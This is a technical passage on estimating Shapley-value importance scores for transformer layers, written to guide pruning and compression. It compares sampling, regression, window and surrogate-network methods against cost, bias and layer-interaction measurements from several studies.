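Ghorbani and Zou had 17,216 filters to score, so even one complete order took a lot of computation. They found that removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to break the network. Once accuracy in an order fell below a threshold, they stopped running the model and gave every remaining filter a contribution of zero for that order. This truncation skipped more than 90% of the runs.

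Truncation adds a bias, which is small for accuracy because a broken classifier can't get much worse than guessing, but the loss has no upper limit. In the four-layer example, suppose the analyst stops each order once the loss has risen by more than 3 nats. Only masking A raises it that much, so any layer masked after A is given a contribution of zero. The average order then takes 2.5 runs instead of 4, but the long-run estimates for B and C fall from 0.35 to 0.18 and the estimate for D falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Sampling more orders wouldn't correct this. The ranking doesn't change here, but truncation has much the same effect as capping the loss and could change another model's ranking.

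Ghorbani and Zou also stopped sampling filters whose place was already clear. They wanted the 100 most important filters, not an accurate value for every one. Their algorithm treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best-paying slot machines without wasting plays on the others. It works as follows:

1. Keep an average contribution for each filter, with an upper and a lower confidence bound.
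2. Find the 100th-highest average.
3. In the next random order, measure only the filters whose bounds lie on either side of that number.
4. Stop when no such filters remain.

On SqueezeNet, a smaller image network with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling needed, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. The method introduces a slight bias because it is more likely to stop sampling a filter when the filter's average happens to be too far from the cut-off. Filters far from the cut-off also get rougher values. Even with both shortcuts, scoring the filters of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines.

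An engineer who wants to remove eight layers could use the same algorithm to find the boundary between the eighth and ninth lowest values. The saving would probably be smaller than for filters, because measuring one layer on its own takes two runs, one before masking it and one after, while neighbouring layers in a full order share runs. If four layers were still undecided, an order would take up to eight runs instead of 32.

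The confidence bounds are a further problem. After t samples with variance V, Ghorbani and Zou allow an error of

√(2V ln(2/δ)/t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

where δ is the chosen probability of failure and R is the range of possible contributions. They could set R to 1 because accuracy can't change by more than 100%. For a loss with V = 1 and a range of 10 nats, 400 samples with δ = 0.1 give an allowance of 0.30, although the standard error is only 0.05. Layers would stay in the sampling long after their place was clear.

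### Fitting a regression to the masks

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples separate masks instead of orders. It gives each layer a score β_i and fits

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + Σ β_i, over the layers i in S

while requiring the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). The fit is a weighted least-squares regression in which a mask that keeps s of the n layers has weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

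C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s layers from n. If the regression includes every mask, the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values. In the earlier two-layer example, layer 1 alone lowers the loss by 6, layer 2 alone by 5, and both together by 7. The scores must add up to 7, and the closest such pair to (6, 5) is (4, 3), the Shapley values.

When there are too many masks to run them all, KernelSHAP draws masks with probabilities proportional to these weights and fits the regression to the draws. Every run then helps to estimate every layer's score, whereas a run within an order is used directly for only two layers' scores. For 32 layers, about a quarter of the draws keep only one layer or mask only one layer. There are only 64 such masks, so storing their results can avoid many repeated runs.

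KernelSHAP's estimates have a small bias. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) built an unbiased version and compared it with the original over 250 repetitions on a model that predicts income from census data. The original had almost no measurable bias and a much lower variance, so they recommend it. Mayer and Wüthrich later showed that the original can't be strictly unbiased, since an unlucky draw of masks may not determine the scores. They also proved that its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of masks, as Covert and Lee had conjectured.

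In KernelSHAP, the analyst can pair each mask with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the layers the first one drops. An order and its reverse already produce complementary masks, because the layers still present partway through one are those already removed at the matching point in the other. Like paired orders, complementary masks give exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two layers. For 32 layers, this takes 31 suitable masks and their complements.

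It is uncertain whether complements help more generally. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that they never increase the variance in large samples, but the proof compares n pairs with n single masks, so the pairs use twice as many runs. For the same number of runs, Covert and Lee can guarantee an improvement only for games that meet a certain condition, though pairing helped in their experiments. *Adalina* (2026) works out when pairing helps a related estimator and finds that pairing can make the estimate worse when the condition fails.

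Little evidence compares regression with sampling orders. In a ten-player test, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orders gave a more precise estimate than a pair of masks but took ten times as many runs, and regression did better per run. Sampling orders works better when layers form groups that don't interact with each other, because any single order gives each group the correct total. In a five-player example, one order and its reverse gave a player's value of −0.815 exactly, while regression gave −0.859 after 100 samples.

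Newer versions of the regression draw masks differently. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends picking the number of kept layers, with every number equally likely, and then choosing that many layers at random. It also adds interaction terms. Including every pair of 32 layers raises the number of coefficients from 32 to 528, which takes more masks to fit. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) studies how many masks are needed for the usual standard-error formula to describe the error well. For n layers, a number of masks that grows as n log⁴ n is enough for KernelSHAP, and n log² n is enough when every number of kept layers is equally likely. The constants are unspecified, so these growth rates don't determine how many masks 32 layers need.

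### Reusing activations

Starting each masked run from the intact model's stored residual stream halves the computation for single-layer scores. It helps much less when sampling orders, because a mask that removes many layers usually removes an early one, which leaves little of the stored stream to reuse. Over a full order of 32 layers, it avoids about 14% of the layer computations.

Reusing the previous run in the same order is better, because the two runs differ by only one layer. If the program has saved the stream at every depth and the next layer to mask is layer 20, it only has to rerun the remaining layers after 20.

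Without reuse, masking every layer in a given order takes 31 + 30 + … + 1 = 496 layer computations. With reuse, masking a layer reruns only the deeper layers that are still present, so each of the 496 pairs of layers adds one computation if the shallower layer is masked first and none otherwise. The shallower layer is masked first in half of all orders, so the average is 248 computations, half as many as without reuse. An order and its reverse together take exactly 496, because each pair adds a computation in exactly one of them.

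Reuse gives the same losses as running the whole model, so it adds no bias, but it does need memory. With 4,096 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, storing the stream after each of the 32 layers takes about 1.1 gigabytes. KernelSHAP benefits less because its masks don't come in a sequence, and a random mask that drops half the layers will drop at least one of the first two about three times in four.

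### What 32 layers cost

Su and colleagues give timings that make the comparison concrete. A greedy search that deletes layers without repairing the gaps tested 319 masked versions of Llama-3.1-8B in 343 seconds on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. That is about 1.1 seconds per model, on 16 sequences of 256 tokens. At this rate:

| Calculation | Masked models | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer scores | 32 | 35 seconds |
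| One order and its reverse | 64 | 70 seconds |
| 400 orders | 12,800 | 4 hours |
| 1,600 orders | 51,200 | 15 hours |
| Every mask of 16 two-layer groups | 65,536 | 20 hours |
| Every mask of 32 layers | 4.3 billion | about 150 years |

If s is 1 nat, 400 orders give a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05 nats, and 1,600 orders give 0.025 nats. The times for sampled orders are probably too high, because the average model in a random order has only half of its 32 layers, while the average model in the greedy search still had about 26. If activations are also reused, 400 orders might take one to two hours.

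A standard deviation of 1 nat is only a guess, and it will be too low for some layers. Suppose three layers are critical, so that masking any one of them raises the loss by 8 nats and masking the other two after that adds nothing. Each has a Shapley value of 2.7 but a standard deviation of 3.8, so 400 orders give a standard error of 0.19. Reaching 0.05 would take about 5,700 orders, or more than two days. That precision would be unnecessary if every other layer has a value below 1, because these three would rank at the top anyway.

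Layers are harder to separate in the middle and lower parts of the ranking, where an engineer chooses what to cut. If two layers differ by 0.01 nats and the standard deviation of their difference is 1, it takes 40,000 orders, or about 16 days of computing, to make the difference twice its standard error. It is more sensible to report such layers as tied.

### Error from the orders and error from the text

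Sampling more layer orders brings the estimates closer to the exact Shapley values on the calibration text. It does not reduce the data error that comes from differences between that text and other text, which remains even when the values are calculated exactly.

Su and colleagues ran every allowed mask, so they had no error from sampling masks and measured data error almost in isolation. In 13 of 17 settings, 16 calibration sequences picked the same best set of layers to remove as the test text. The 100% agreement with 64 sequences, on two of the models, is weaker evidence because the pool held only 64 sequences, so every draw would have been identical unless repeats were allowed.

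The data error and the sampling error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a layer's Shapley value varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats. With 16 sequences, the data error is 0.4/√16 = 0.1 nats. If the sampling error from 400 orders is 0.05, the total error is 0.112. Quadrupling the orders to 1,600 takes 15 hours and lowers the total to 0.103, while doubling the text to 32 sequences takes about 8 hours and lowers it to 0.087.

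An analyst can find out which error is larger by storing the loss on each sequence separately. Shapley values are additive, so the value on the whole text is the mean of the values on its equal-length sequences, and the same runs provide an estimate for each sequence. The spread of these estimates shows roughly how large the data error is.

Another option is to use new text for every order, much as Ghorbani and Zou drew a fresh batch of 128 images each time. A layer's rises then vary with both the order and the text, and s/√m covers both errors. For 32 layers, this requires one extra run per order to get the intact model's loss on the new sequences. In the example, 400 orders would use 6,400 sequences instead of 16, and the total error would fall from 0.112 to roughly 0.05. All the masks within an order still have to run on the same sequences.

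## Cheaper estimates built for layered networks

Sampling random orders uses much of its computation on models that hardly work. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size equal weight, so in a 32-layer model half the weight in a layer's score goes to comparisons in which at least 16 of the other 31 layers are already masked. Several newer methods skip most of these masks, and some also use the order of the layers to choose which masks to run. They take minutes instead of hours, but each estimates something other than the Shapley value.

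### The weight on broken models

Counting missing layers understates the problem, because losing a single critical layer can ruin a model. Suppose k layers are critical and the layers are added in random order. A non-critical layer is added after all k of them with probability 1/(k + 1). Su and colleagues found three critical groups among the 16 two-layer groups of Llama 3.1 8B, and five among the 17 of Gemma 3 4B. If the groups are the players, a non-critical group gets three quarters of its Shapley weight in Llama, and five sixths in Gemma, from models that lack at least one critical group.

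Sun and colleagues argue that many of these coalitions are meaningless for evaluating a language model. They give the example of an eight-layer model in which only the first and last layers are active. The last layer then works on a stream that has skipped six layers of processing, so measuring its contribution there reveals little about what it does in normal use. An engineer who plans to cut four layers out of 32 also doesn't need to know how the model performs with most of its layers missing.

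An average over fewer masks isn't the Shapley value. If the weights still depend only on how many layers are masked, the scores keep symmetry, additivity and the null-player condition but lose efficiency, which means they may not add up to the total. Rescaling the scores to match the total would require a different factor for each text, so they would no longer be additive.

Masking only a few layers at a time can also miss a whole function of the network. Suppose any one of three layers can perform a function the model needs. Masking one or two of them doesn't change the loss, so a method that never masks more than two layers gives all three a score of zero. That score is still right for choosing layers to cut, as long as the engineer cuts no more than two of the three. But it doesn't work for dividing up credit, and a layer's share of the sum of such scores is not its share of the model's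 performance.

### Runs of up to four neighbours

Zhang and colleagues treat the 64 attention and feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B as the players and use accuracy on six question sets as the value. They only use masks that remove at most four layers, all next to each other.

1. Run the intact model on the questions.
2. Mask each layer alone, then every run of two, three and four neighbouring layers.
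3. For each layer, compare the masks that differ only in that layer, and average the differences in accuracy.

There are 64 + 63 + 62 + 61 = 250 such masks. Zhang and colleagues' formula, (N + N_min)(N − N_min)/2, gives 248 for N = 64 layers with at least N_min = 60 remaining.

For a layer in the middle of the network, these masks allow only seven comparisons. One is the single-layer score. In the other six, the layer is at one end of a run of two, three or four masked layers, because restoring a layer inside a run would leave a gap in the mask. The comparisons involve zero to three other missing layers. Those four coalition sizes account for 4/64, or 6.25%, of the Shapley weight, but the seven comparisons account for only about 1.6%.

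The result depends heavily on how step 3 averages the comparisons. After most coalitions are left out, the standard Shapley weights put 97% of the remaining weight on the single-layer comparison, so the method would do little more than reproduce single-layer scores. If each run length counts equally, that comparison gets 25%. Zhang and colleagues give the standard weights but no rule for rescaling them. Their results suggest that the longer runs carried substantial weight, because single-layer drops alone would give the top three layers of Llama 3 8B about 47% of the total, and the published figure is 29%.

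They call the highest-scoring layers "cornerstone layers". The table gives these layers' share of the total and compares the average accuracy lost by masking one of them with the average lost by masking one of the other layers. Blocks are numbered from 1.

| Model | Cornerstone layers | Share of total | Drop, cornerstone layer | Drop, other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 1, feed-forward 1 and 2 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
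| Llama 3 70B | Attention 1, feed-forward 1 and 4 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 1, experts 1 and 2 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Three average layers out of 64 would have 4.7% of the total, so the concentration in Llama 3 8B is about six times what an equal split would give. In Llama 3 70B, which has 160 attention and feed-forward layers, it is about twenty times. Masking one cornerstone layer usually reduced the Llama models' accuracy to chance, but Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six question sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using only some of the experts for each token acts as regularisation, which helps prevent over-reliance on any single layer of experts.

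The single-layer drops are good evidence that these early layers matter, but weaker evidence that the Shapley estimates are accurate, because the estimates are calculated using the same drops.

A layer's share on a single task can also differ widely from its average. In Zhang and colleagues' per-task plots for Llama 3 8B, neither layer of the first block is among the top four on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The feed-forward layer of the second block leads with 18.6%, followed by the feed-forward layer of the last block with 9.9%. In Mixtral, the attention layer of the last block gets 28.2% on BoolQ, more than any cornerstone layer, but at most 9.8% on any other set. Damaged models score erratically on BoolQ, so the 28.2% may not mean much.

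Zhang and colleagues did not test their assumption that contributions under heavier masks are close to zero and can be left out without changing the order of the layers. Models start to guess only after losing many more than four of 64 layers. When Ding and colleagues cut carefully chosen blocks from Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on nine tests fell from 61.9% to 57.8% after three blocks (six attention and feed-forward layers) and to 39.5% after twelve. Contributions in that range are not close to zero, and including them could change the order of the layers. Zhang and colleagues do list possible sampling bias as a limitation of their study.

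They also suggest that the other layers work together and partly duplicate each other, so these layers can contribute a lot together even though each contributes little. Testing that would require masking many of these layers at once, including layers far apart, which their sampling method excludes.

### A sliding window

Sun and colleagues mask layers that need not be adjacent but must fall within a small window, usually of five layers. They treat whole blocks as the players and use 1/perplexity as the value.

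1. Centre the window on the layer to be scored, with two neighbours on each side. At either end of the network, shift the window inwards so that it still holds five layers.
2. Keep every layer outside the window.
3. Run the model under every combination of kept and masked layers inside the window.
4. Compute the layer's Shapley value as if the five layers in the window were the only players.

The weight in step 4 needs care. Sun and colleagues print T!/(|S|!(T − |S| − 1)!), where T is the number of layers, which is the standard Shapley weight upside down. The correct weight for a window of five, when k of the four neighbours are present, is

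k!(4 − k)!/5!

or 1/5, 1/20, 1/30, 1/20 and 1/5 for k from 0 to 4. There are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 ways to choose the neighbours, so every size gets a fifth of the weight in total. With the printed formula, the cases with two neighbours present would get 51%.

An older method for input features uses the correct weight. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) scored each word of a text by its effect in combinations of nearby words, with weights that match the size of the neighbourhood. They proved that the expected error is at most 4ε if a word's statistical dependence on distant words, given the nearby ones, is at most ε. The bound doesn't transfer to layers because they are parts of a computation, not random variables. Chen and colleagues also remove all the distant words, whereas Sun and colleagues keep all the distant layers.

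Keeping them makes it easy to state what the window score measures. Since nothing outside the window is ever masked, the score is

φ̂_i = Σ μ(R)/|R|, over all sets R that contain i and lie inside i's window

where μ(R) is the interaction term, counted from the intact model. The Shapley value is the same sum without the restriction to a window. A window of one layer gives the single-layer score, and a window as wide as the network gives the exact Shapley value.

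The scores from different windows don't form a consistent set. In the earlier four-layer example, A is critical, B and C can stand in for each other, and D adds 0.2 regardless. Suppose the layers come in that order and the window holds three.

| Layer | Window | Window score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| B | A, B, C | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| D | B, C, D | 0.2 | 0.2 |

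B and C contribute equally to every coalition, yet C scores higher because its window leaves out A. The window method therefore breaks symmetry. It also breaks efficiency, because the scores sum to 4.85 while masking everything increases the loss by 4.7. In a real network, layers whose windows just miss a critical layer could score higher than equally useful layers whose windows include it.

For LLaMA-7B, which has 32 blocks, Sun and colleagues count 512 subsets, or 16 combinations of neighbours for each layer. Each combination needs two runs, one with the layer and one without, but neighbouring windows share many masks. Their program stores and reuses results, so it only has to run 464 distinct masks. In general, L layers and a window of width w need (L − w + 2) × 2^(w−1) masks.

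### How much a window leaves out

Zhang and Sun both justify their choice of masks by saying that layers interact mainly with their neighbours. That is true, but the interaction fades slowly with distance. Su and colleagues, whose measurements the next section covers, found that the interaction between two non-critical layers decays roughly exponentially, with a decay length between 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. Little interaction is left beyond about ten layers.

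A window of width 5 includes two layers on each side, so the nearest layers it leaves out are at distance 3. At that distance, the interaction is still e^(−2/2.9), or 50%, of its size between direct neighbours in Gemma, and e^(−2/6.4), or 73%, in Llama. Summing the exponential over distances 1 to 10 gives a rough figure for the share of a layer's pair interactions that a window includes. The times assume 1.1 seconds per masked model, as in the previous section.

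| Window width | Masks for 32 layers | Time | Pair interactions included, Gemma | Pair interactions included, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 2 minutes | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 464 | 9 minutes | 51% | 34% |
| 7 | 1,728 | 32 minutes | 67% | 47% |
| 15 | 311,296 | 4 days | 94% | 84% |

These shares are for non-critical layers away from the ends of the network, when the window masks layers by deletion and the value is minus the loss, as in Su and colleagues' measurements. Sun and colleagues use 1/perplexity as the value, so the interactions will differ somewhat.

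Leaving out half or two thirds of the pair interactions distorts the ranking less than it distorts the scores. The missing terms are mostly positive, and layers in the middle of the network lose similar amounts, so their order could stay the same. Comparing a middle layer with one near the end is less reliable, because the layer near the end has fewer distant layers to interact with and so loses less.

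Sun and colleagues tried window widths of 3, 5 and 7 and report that the choice hardly matters. They judged this by the perplexity of pruned models, which was similar across widths in most cases, but for one pruning method on OPT-6.7B it was 525, 308 and 662. Their pruning method also limits how much the scores can change each layer's pruning ratio, so similar perplexities don't show that the scores were similar. Comparing window scores with exact Shapley values on a 12-layer model would be a more direct test.

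With nearly the same number of runs, an analyst could measure every pair instead. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so the pairs, the single layers and the intact model take 529 runs. Each layer's score is then its single-layer score plus half of its interaction with every other layer, however far apart they are. This estimate leaves out all groups of three or more, including those inside a window, and it fails badly for critical layers. If masking one or more of three critical layers always raises the loss by 8 nats, each pair has an interaction of −8, and each layer's estimate is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 instead of its Shapley value of about 2.7. The analyst would have to identify the critical layers from their single-layer scores first and leave them unmasked in all the remaining runs.

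### Predicting the masked models

Ding and colleagues don't restrict the masks to neighbours. They run a sample of masks, train a small network to predict the results, and then use the predictions in place of further runs. For a 32-layer model the procedure is:

1. Draw 8,000 masks, divided equally among those that keep 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18 layers.
2. Run each masked model on ten short passages of up to 128 tokens, and record the original perplexity divided by the masked perplexity.
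3. Train the small network on these results. Its inputs are the 32 switches, it has one hidden layer of 64 units, and its output is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Draw 80,000 masks from the same five sizes. For each layer, predict the score with the layer switched on and off, and average the differences.

Here, an average of about eight other layers are missing in each comparison, versus 15.5 for the Shapley value. The number ranges from 1 to 14, depending on whether the drawn mask already includes the layer. The average therefore leaves out the comparison that removes only the layer being ranked, as well as any model that has lost more than half its layers.

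This makes the three methods easy to compare. An interaction between two layers counts towards one of them only when the other is also missing, so the interaction's weight is the weighted fraction of comparisons in which the other layer is missing.

| Score | Weight on the interaction with another layer |
|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, if run lengths count equally | 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8 at distances 1, 2 and 3, then 0 |
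| Sun and colleagues, width 5 | 1/2 up to distance 2, then 0 |
| Ding and colleagues | 1/4 at any distance |

Zhang and colleagues count attention and feed-forward layers separately when measuring distance, so a distance of 2 is one whole block. Ding and colleagues' average is the only one of the three estimates that includes interactions between distant pairs, though it gives them half the weight that the Shapley value does. It credits each layer in a group of three with about 7% of the group's interaction, compared with 33% under the Shapley value.

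The small network may not have learned these interactions accurately, even though its predictions fit the measured scores well overall. On new masks of the same five sizes for Llama 2 7B, they explained about 94% of the variation in the scores (R² of 0.94 to 0.95). Scores fall as more layers are masked, so a network that only counted layers would explain some of that variation. An R² of 0.94 also leaves a typical error of about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation, which could matter because a layer's contribution is a small difference between two predictions. Drawing 80,000 masks reduces random sampling error but not consistent errors in the network's predictions. Reporting R² separately for each number of kept layers would be a better test.

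The predictions also aren't reliable far beyond the training masks. When Ding and colleagues replaced two of the five sizes with masks that keep 16 and 14 layers, R² fell to 0.87. When they also replaced a third size with masks that keep 12 layers, it fell to 0.25. The network therefore doesn't make the full Shapley value easier to compute, because that value requires scores for masks that remove many more layers.

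The rankings were fairly repeatable. Training on 5,000, 8,000, 10,000 or 15,000 masks gave the same nine lowest-scoring layers. The order within the nine changed, so an engineer removing only six layers could end up removing different ones depending on the number of masks. The six lowest-scoring layers with 8,000 masks and the six lowest with 15,000 had only four in common.

Ding and colleagues also repeated the procedure with heavier masks, which gives the most direct evidence on whether broken models should count. The table shows the nine lowest-scoring layers of Llama 2 7B, with layers numbered from 0.

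| Layers kept in the masks | Nine lowest-scoring layers | In common with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 27, 24, 21, 18 | 10, 11, 12, 18, 21, 23, 24, 25, 27 | 9 |
| 30, 27, 24, 21, 10 | 7, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, 23, 24, 25 | 7 |
| 30, 27, 14, 12, 10 | 11, 12, 14, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 25 | 7 |
| 30, 16, 14, 12, 10 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 14, 20, 21, 25, 26 | 3 |
| No set numbers | 3, 8, 12, 15, 16, 17, 19, 28, 30 | 1 |

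Two random sets of nine layers would share 2.5 layers on average, so the last two rankings are practically unrelated to the first. Pruning by them also gave worse results. The choice of coalitions can therefore matter far more than the number of masks.

The reason is less clear. Layers may really have different roles in a heavily masked model, or the heavy masks may give the small network little to learn from, because a broken model's perplexity ratio is close to zero with or without any given layer. Repeating the experiment with the loss as the value would help to separate the two explanations, since the loss keeps changing after the ratio has flattened out.

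Ding and colleagues report that the 8,000 runs took about 15 minutes on a single V100 (an older data-centre chip), training took less than a minute, and the predictions took another 15 minutes. Running all the comparisons on the real model would take 80,000 × 32, or 2.56 million, runs. They give the time as 320 hours in their text and about 160 in a table, but at their rate of 8,000 runs in 15 minutes it would be 80 hours.

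Even the 80-hour figure overstates the saving, because 2.56 million runs aren't necessary. The small network's only information about the language model comes from the 8,000 results it was trained on. The same number of runs would be enough to evaluate 250 complete random orders of 32 layers, or to fit a regression of the kind KernelSHAP uses, and a fair comparison would be with those methods.

### Masking with the planned compression

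Sun and colleagues score layers by deleting them, then use the scores to decide how many weights to set to zero within each layer. Their method keeps every layer and zeroes fewer weights in those with high scores. However, a model that fails when a layer is deleted may still work when only half of that layer's weights are removed.

*CoopQ* (2025) avoids this mismatch in quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. It masks a layer by lowering the precision of its weights. The paper's other reason for not deleting layers is that deletion damages the model so much that the Shapley estimates have high variance.

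Marini (2026), in *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning*, applied the idea to Sun and colleagues' window. The planned compression was 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, a pattern that recent Nvidia chips can use to save memory and time. A masked layer in the window keeps running with its pruned weights. Marini tried two rules for choosing which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also uses the size of the activations each weight multiplies.

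In Llama 2 7B, the first, second and last blocks stood out with high scores when the mask was deletion. With magnitude pruning as the mask, the last block still stood out and the first kept a moderate to high score. With Wanda, the first block scored so low that it was the fourth to be pruned. How much a model relies on a layer is evidently different from how much pruning damages that layer, and the damage depends on the pruning rule. On Llama 2 7B, the best order usually came from the mask most similar to the planned pruning, but results on four other models were mixed.

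The difference between the deletion scores and the others could come partly from the weights or the text samples. Sun and colleagues don't state how their weight applies inside a window, so Marini tried two versions and kept whichever worked better for each kind of mask. Both versions use the number of layers in the whole network where they should use 5, the size of the window. In a 32-layer network, the version used with the pruned masks therefore puts 87.5% of the weight on the comparison in which all four neighbours are intact, which makes it nearly a single-layer score. The version used with deletion puts 87.5% on the comparison in which all four neighbours are missing. Marini also used 128 text samples for the pruned masks and 32 for deletion. Magnitude pruning and Wanda can be compared more directly, since both used the same weights and the same number of samples.

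Marini also scored attention and feed-forward layers separately. In each five-block window, Marini split only the block being scored and kept or masked each of its four neighbours as a whole. This gave six players and 2^6, or 64, masks per window. Splitting all five blocks would have given ten players and 2^10, or 1,024, masks. Feed-forward layers scored higher than attention layers through the middle of the network, perhaps only because they have more weights.

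Masking with the planned compression also removes most of the reason for avoiding heavy masks. When every block of Llama 2 7B is masked by pruning it with Wanda, the model still works, with a perplexity of 11.55 compared with 5.47 for the original. An analyst could therefore sample complete random orders, as in the previous section, and estimate true Shapley values without breaking the model in any run. However, the total rise in loss is only 0.75 nats, or 0.023 per block on average, so it takes more text to tell the blocks apart.

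## How layers interact when several are masked

The estimates in the previous section skip most masks, so each relies on an assumption about which layers interact. A window score leaves out interactions between distant layers, and a pairwise score leaves out interactions among three or more layers. To measure how layers interact, Su and colleagues divided four language models into two-layer groups, removed every possible set of up to six groups, and recorded the loss each time.

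### Every set of up to six groups

| Model | Groups | Most groups removed at once | Masked models | Share of all masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 6 | 6,475 | 40% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 6 | 21,777 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 6 | 14,892 | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 4 | 6,195 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, single layers | 28 | 3 | 3,682 | 0.001% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the number of groups, and the masked models total roughly 53,000, as Su and colleagues report. Su and colleagues scored these sets twice, first with plain deletion and then with a linear repair.

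The interaction term μ(R) depends only on the losses for R and its subsets, so the terms for sets of up to six groups (four for Qwen3-14B) are exact on the text used. Exact Shapley values would also require the losses for larger sets, which this design leaves out.

Su and colleagues summarise the interactions as a share of the loss increase. For each set of groups, they subtract the sum of the groups' separate scores from the measured loss increase. They average the absolute difference over all sets with the same number of groups, then divide by the average size of the loss increase. If no groups interacted, the share would be zero.

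| Model | Share with two groups removed | Share with the most groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% |

Adding up single-group scores is therefore a tolerable way to estimate the effect of masking two groups together, but a poor one for six. These averages ignore the sign of the gap, although the sum is too high for some sets and too low for others.

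### Critical groups and close neighbours

Summing the loss increases from single removals overestimates the effect of removing critical groups together. A group is critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Qwen3-1.7B has four critical groups, Gemma has five and the other two models have three each, usually at the start of the network. Their pair terms are large and negative because the loss saturates, so once one removal has severely damaged the model, a second adds little loss. Every optimal set keeps all the critical groups.

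Among the other groups, the pair term is positive and shrinks as the groups get farther apart, with the decay lengths of 2.9 to 6.4 layers used earlier to judge window widths. When three groups are masked, pair terms account for 52% to 76% of the gap, and the interaction among all three accounts for the rest. Terms involving three or more groups grow as more groups are masked. Su and colleagues found the same structure when they removed single layers from Qwen3-1.7B, so the two-layer grouping didn't create it.

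These positive terms add most to the loss when the masked groups form a solid block. Suppose neighbouring groups have a pair term of 0.4 nats, which halves with each further step. A block of four groups contains three pairs at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so its interactions add 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.7 nats. Two runs of two groups, far apart, add only 0.8 nats. If all the groups have the same single-group score, masking the block makes perplexity 2.5 times as high as masking the two runs.

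The measured penalty for requiring masked layers to be contiguous varies widely. This table shows how much higher perplexity was, without repair, with the best contiguous block than with the best set of layers, contiguous or not.

| Model | 3 groups removed | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
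| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | – | – |

Removing the groups with the lowest single-group scores leads to the same problem, because those groups tend to be close together in depth. With four groups removed, this method gave a perplexity 33% above the optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma.

GPT-2 Medium shows a weaker version of the pattern. In *No Free Swap*, removing two layers together raised perplexity by 11.8%, while the increases from removing each alone sum to 10.5%. Part of that gap arises because percentage increases compound, so perplexity would rise by about 10.8% even if the two losses simply added up. The remaining interaction is only about 0.01 nats. The two layers were probably 5 and 15, since their separate increases sum to 10.5%. Su and colleagues would also expect almost no interaction between layers that far apart.

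This pattern has exceptions. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that can run some of its layers a second time. Removing everything the second pass adds to the residual stream raised the loss by 13.38 thousandths of a nat, a quarter of the 53.30 obtained by removing each repeated layer's contribution separately and adding up the increases. Each separate removal left the other repeated layers running on an altered stream, whereas removing the whole pass probably left a path on which the model already worked well.

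### What this does to Shapley values

A layer's Shapley value is its single-layer score plus half of each pair term that includes it, a third of each such triple term, and so on. Negative terms therefore lower the Shapley values of critical layers below their single-layer scores. Each of the three critical layers in the earlier example has a single-layer score of 8 nats but a Shapley value of about 2.7. Both methods would still rank these layers highest.

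For the other layers, the two patterns have opposite effects on the Shapley value. For example, a group might have a single-group score of 0.2 and a pair term of 0.4 with each of its two neighbours. With no critical layers and no other interactions, its Shapley value would be 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, three times its single-group score.

Suppose there are also three critical groups, and once any one of them is masked, further masking doesn't change the loss. The group's own score of 0.2 then counts only when it is masked before all three, which happens in a quarter of the orders. A neighbour's pair term counts only if the neighbour is masked first, the group second and the critical groups later, which has a probability of 1/20. The Shapley value is 0.2/4 + 0.8/20 = 0.09, less than half the single-group score.

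Real models don't saturate this completely, and the enumeration stops too early to show where the true values fall. But critical layers can clearly hide the neighbour effects that an analyst hoped Shapley values would include. One remedy is to keep the critical layers unmasked and treat only the others as players. The values then divide the loss increase from masking all the non-critical layers, and don't measure the importance of the critical ones.

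### Why neighbours cost more together

A common explanation for why the effects of removing layers don't add up is that removing one layer changes the input to the next. Kim and colleagues give this explanation, and *No Free Swap* gives a similar one. On this view, the second removal raises the loss more because the remaining layers are already receiving inputs unlike those in training.

Su and colleagues tested this by replacing each removed group with its mean output, which keeps the stream closer to normal. The pair term for neighbours rose from +0.38 under plain deletion to +0.55, when it should have shrunk if unfamiliar inputs caused the interaction. They conclude that the interaction comes from the lost computation. The result is good evidence that a shift in the average stream isn't the cause, but the mean restores only the constant part of a layer's output, so the test can't exclude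 every effect of unfamiliar inputs.

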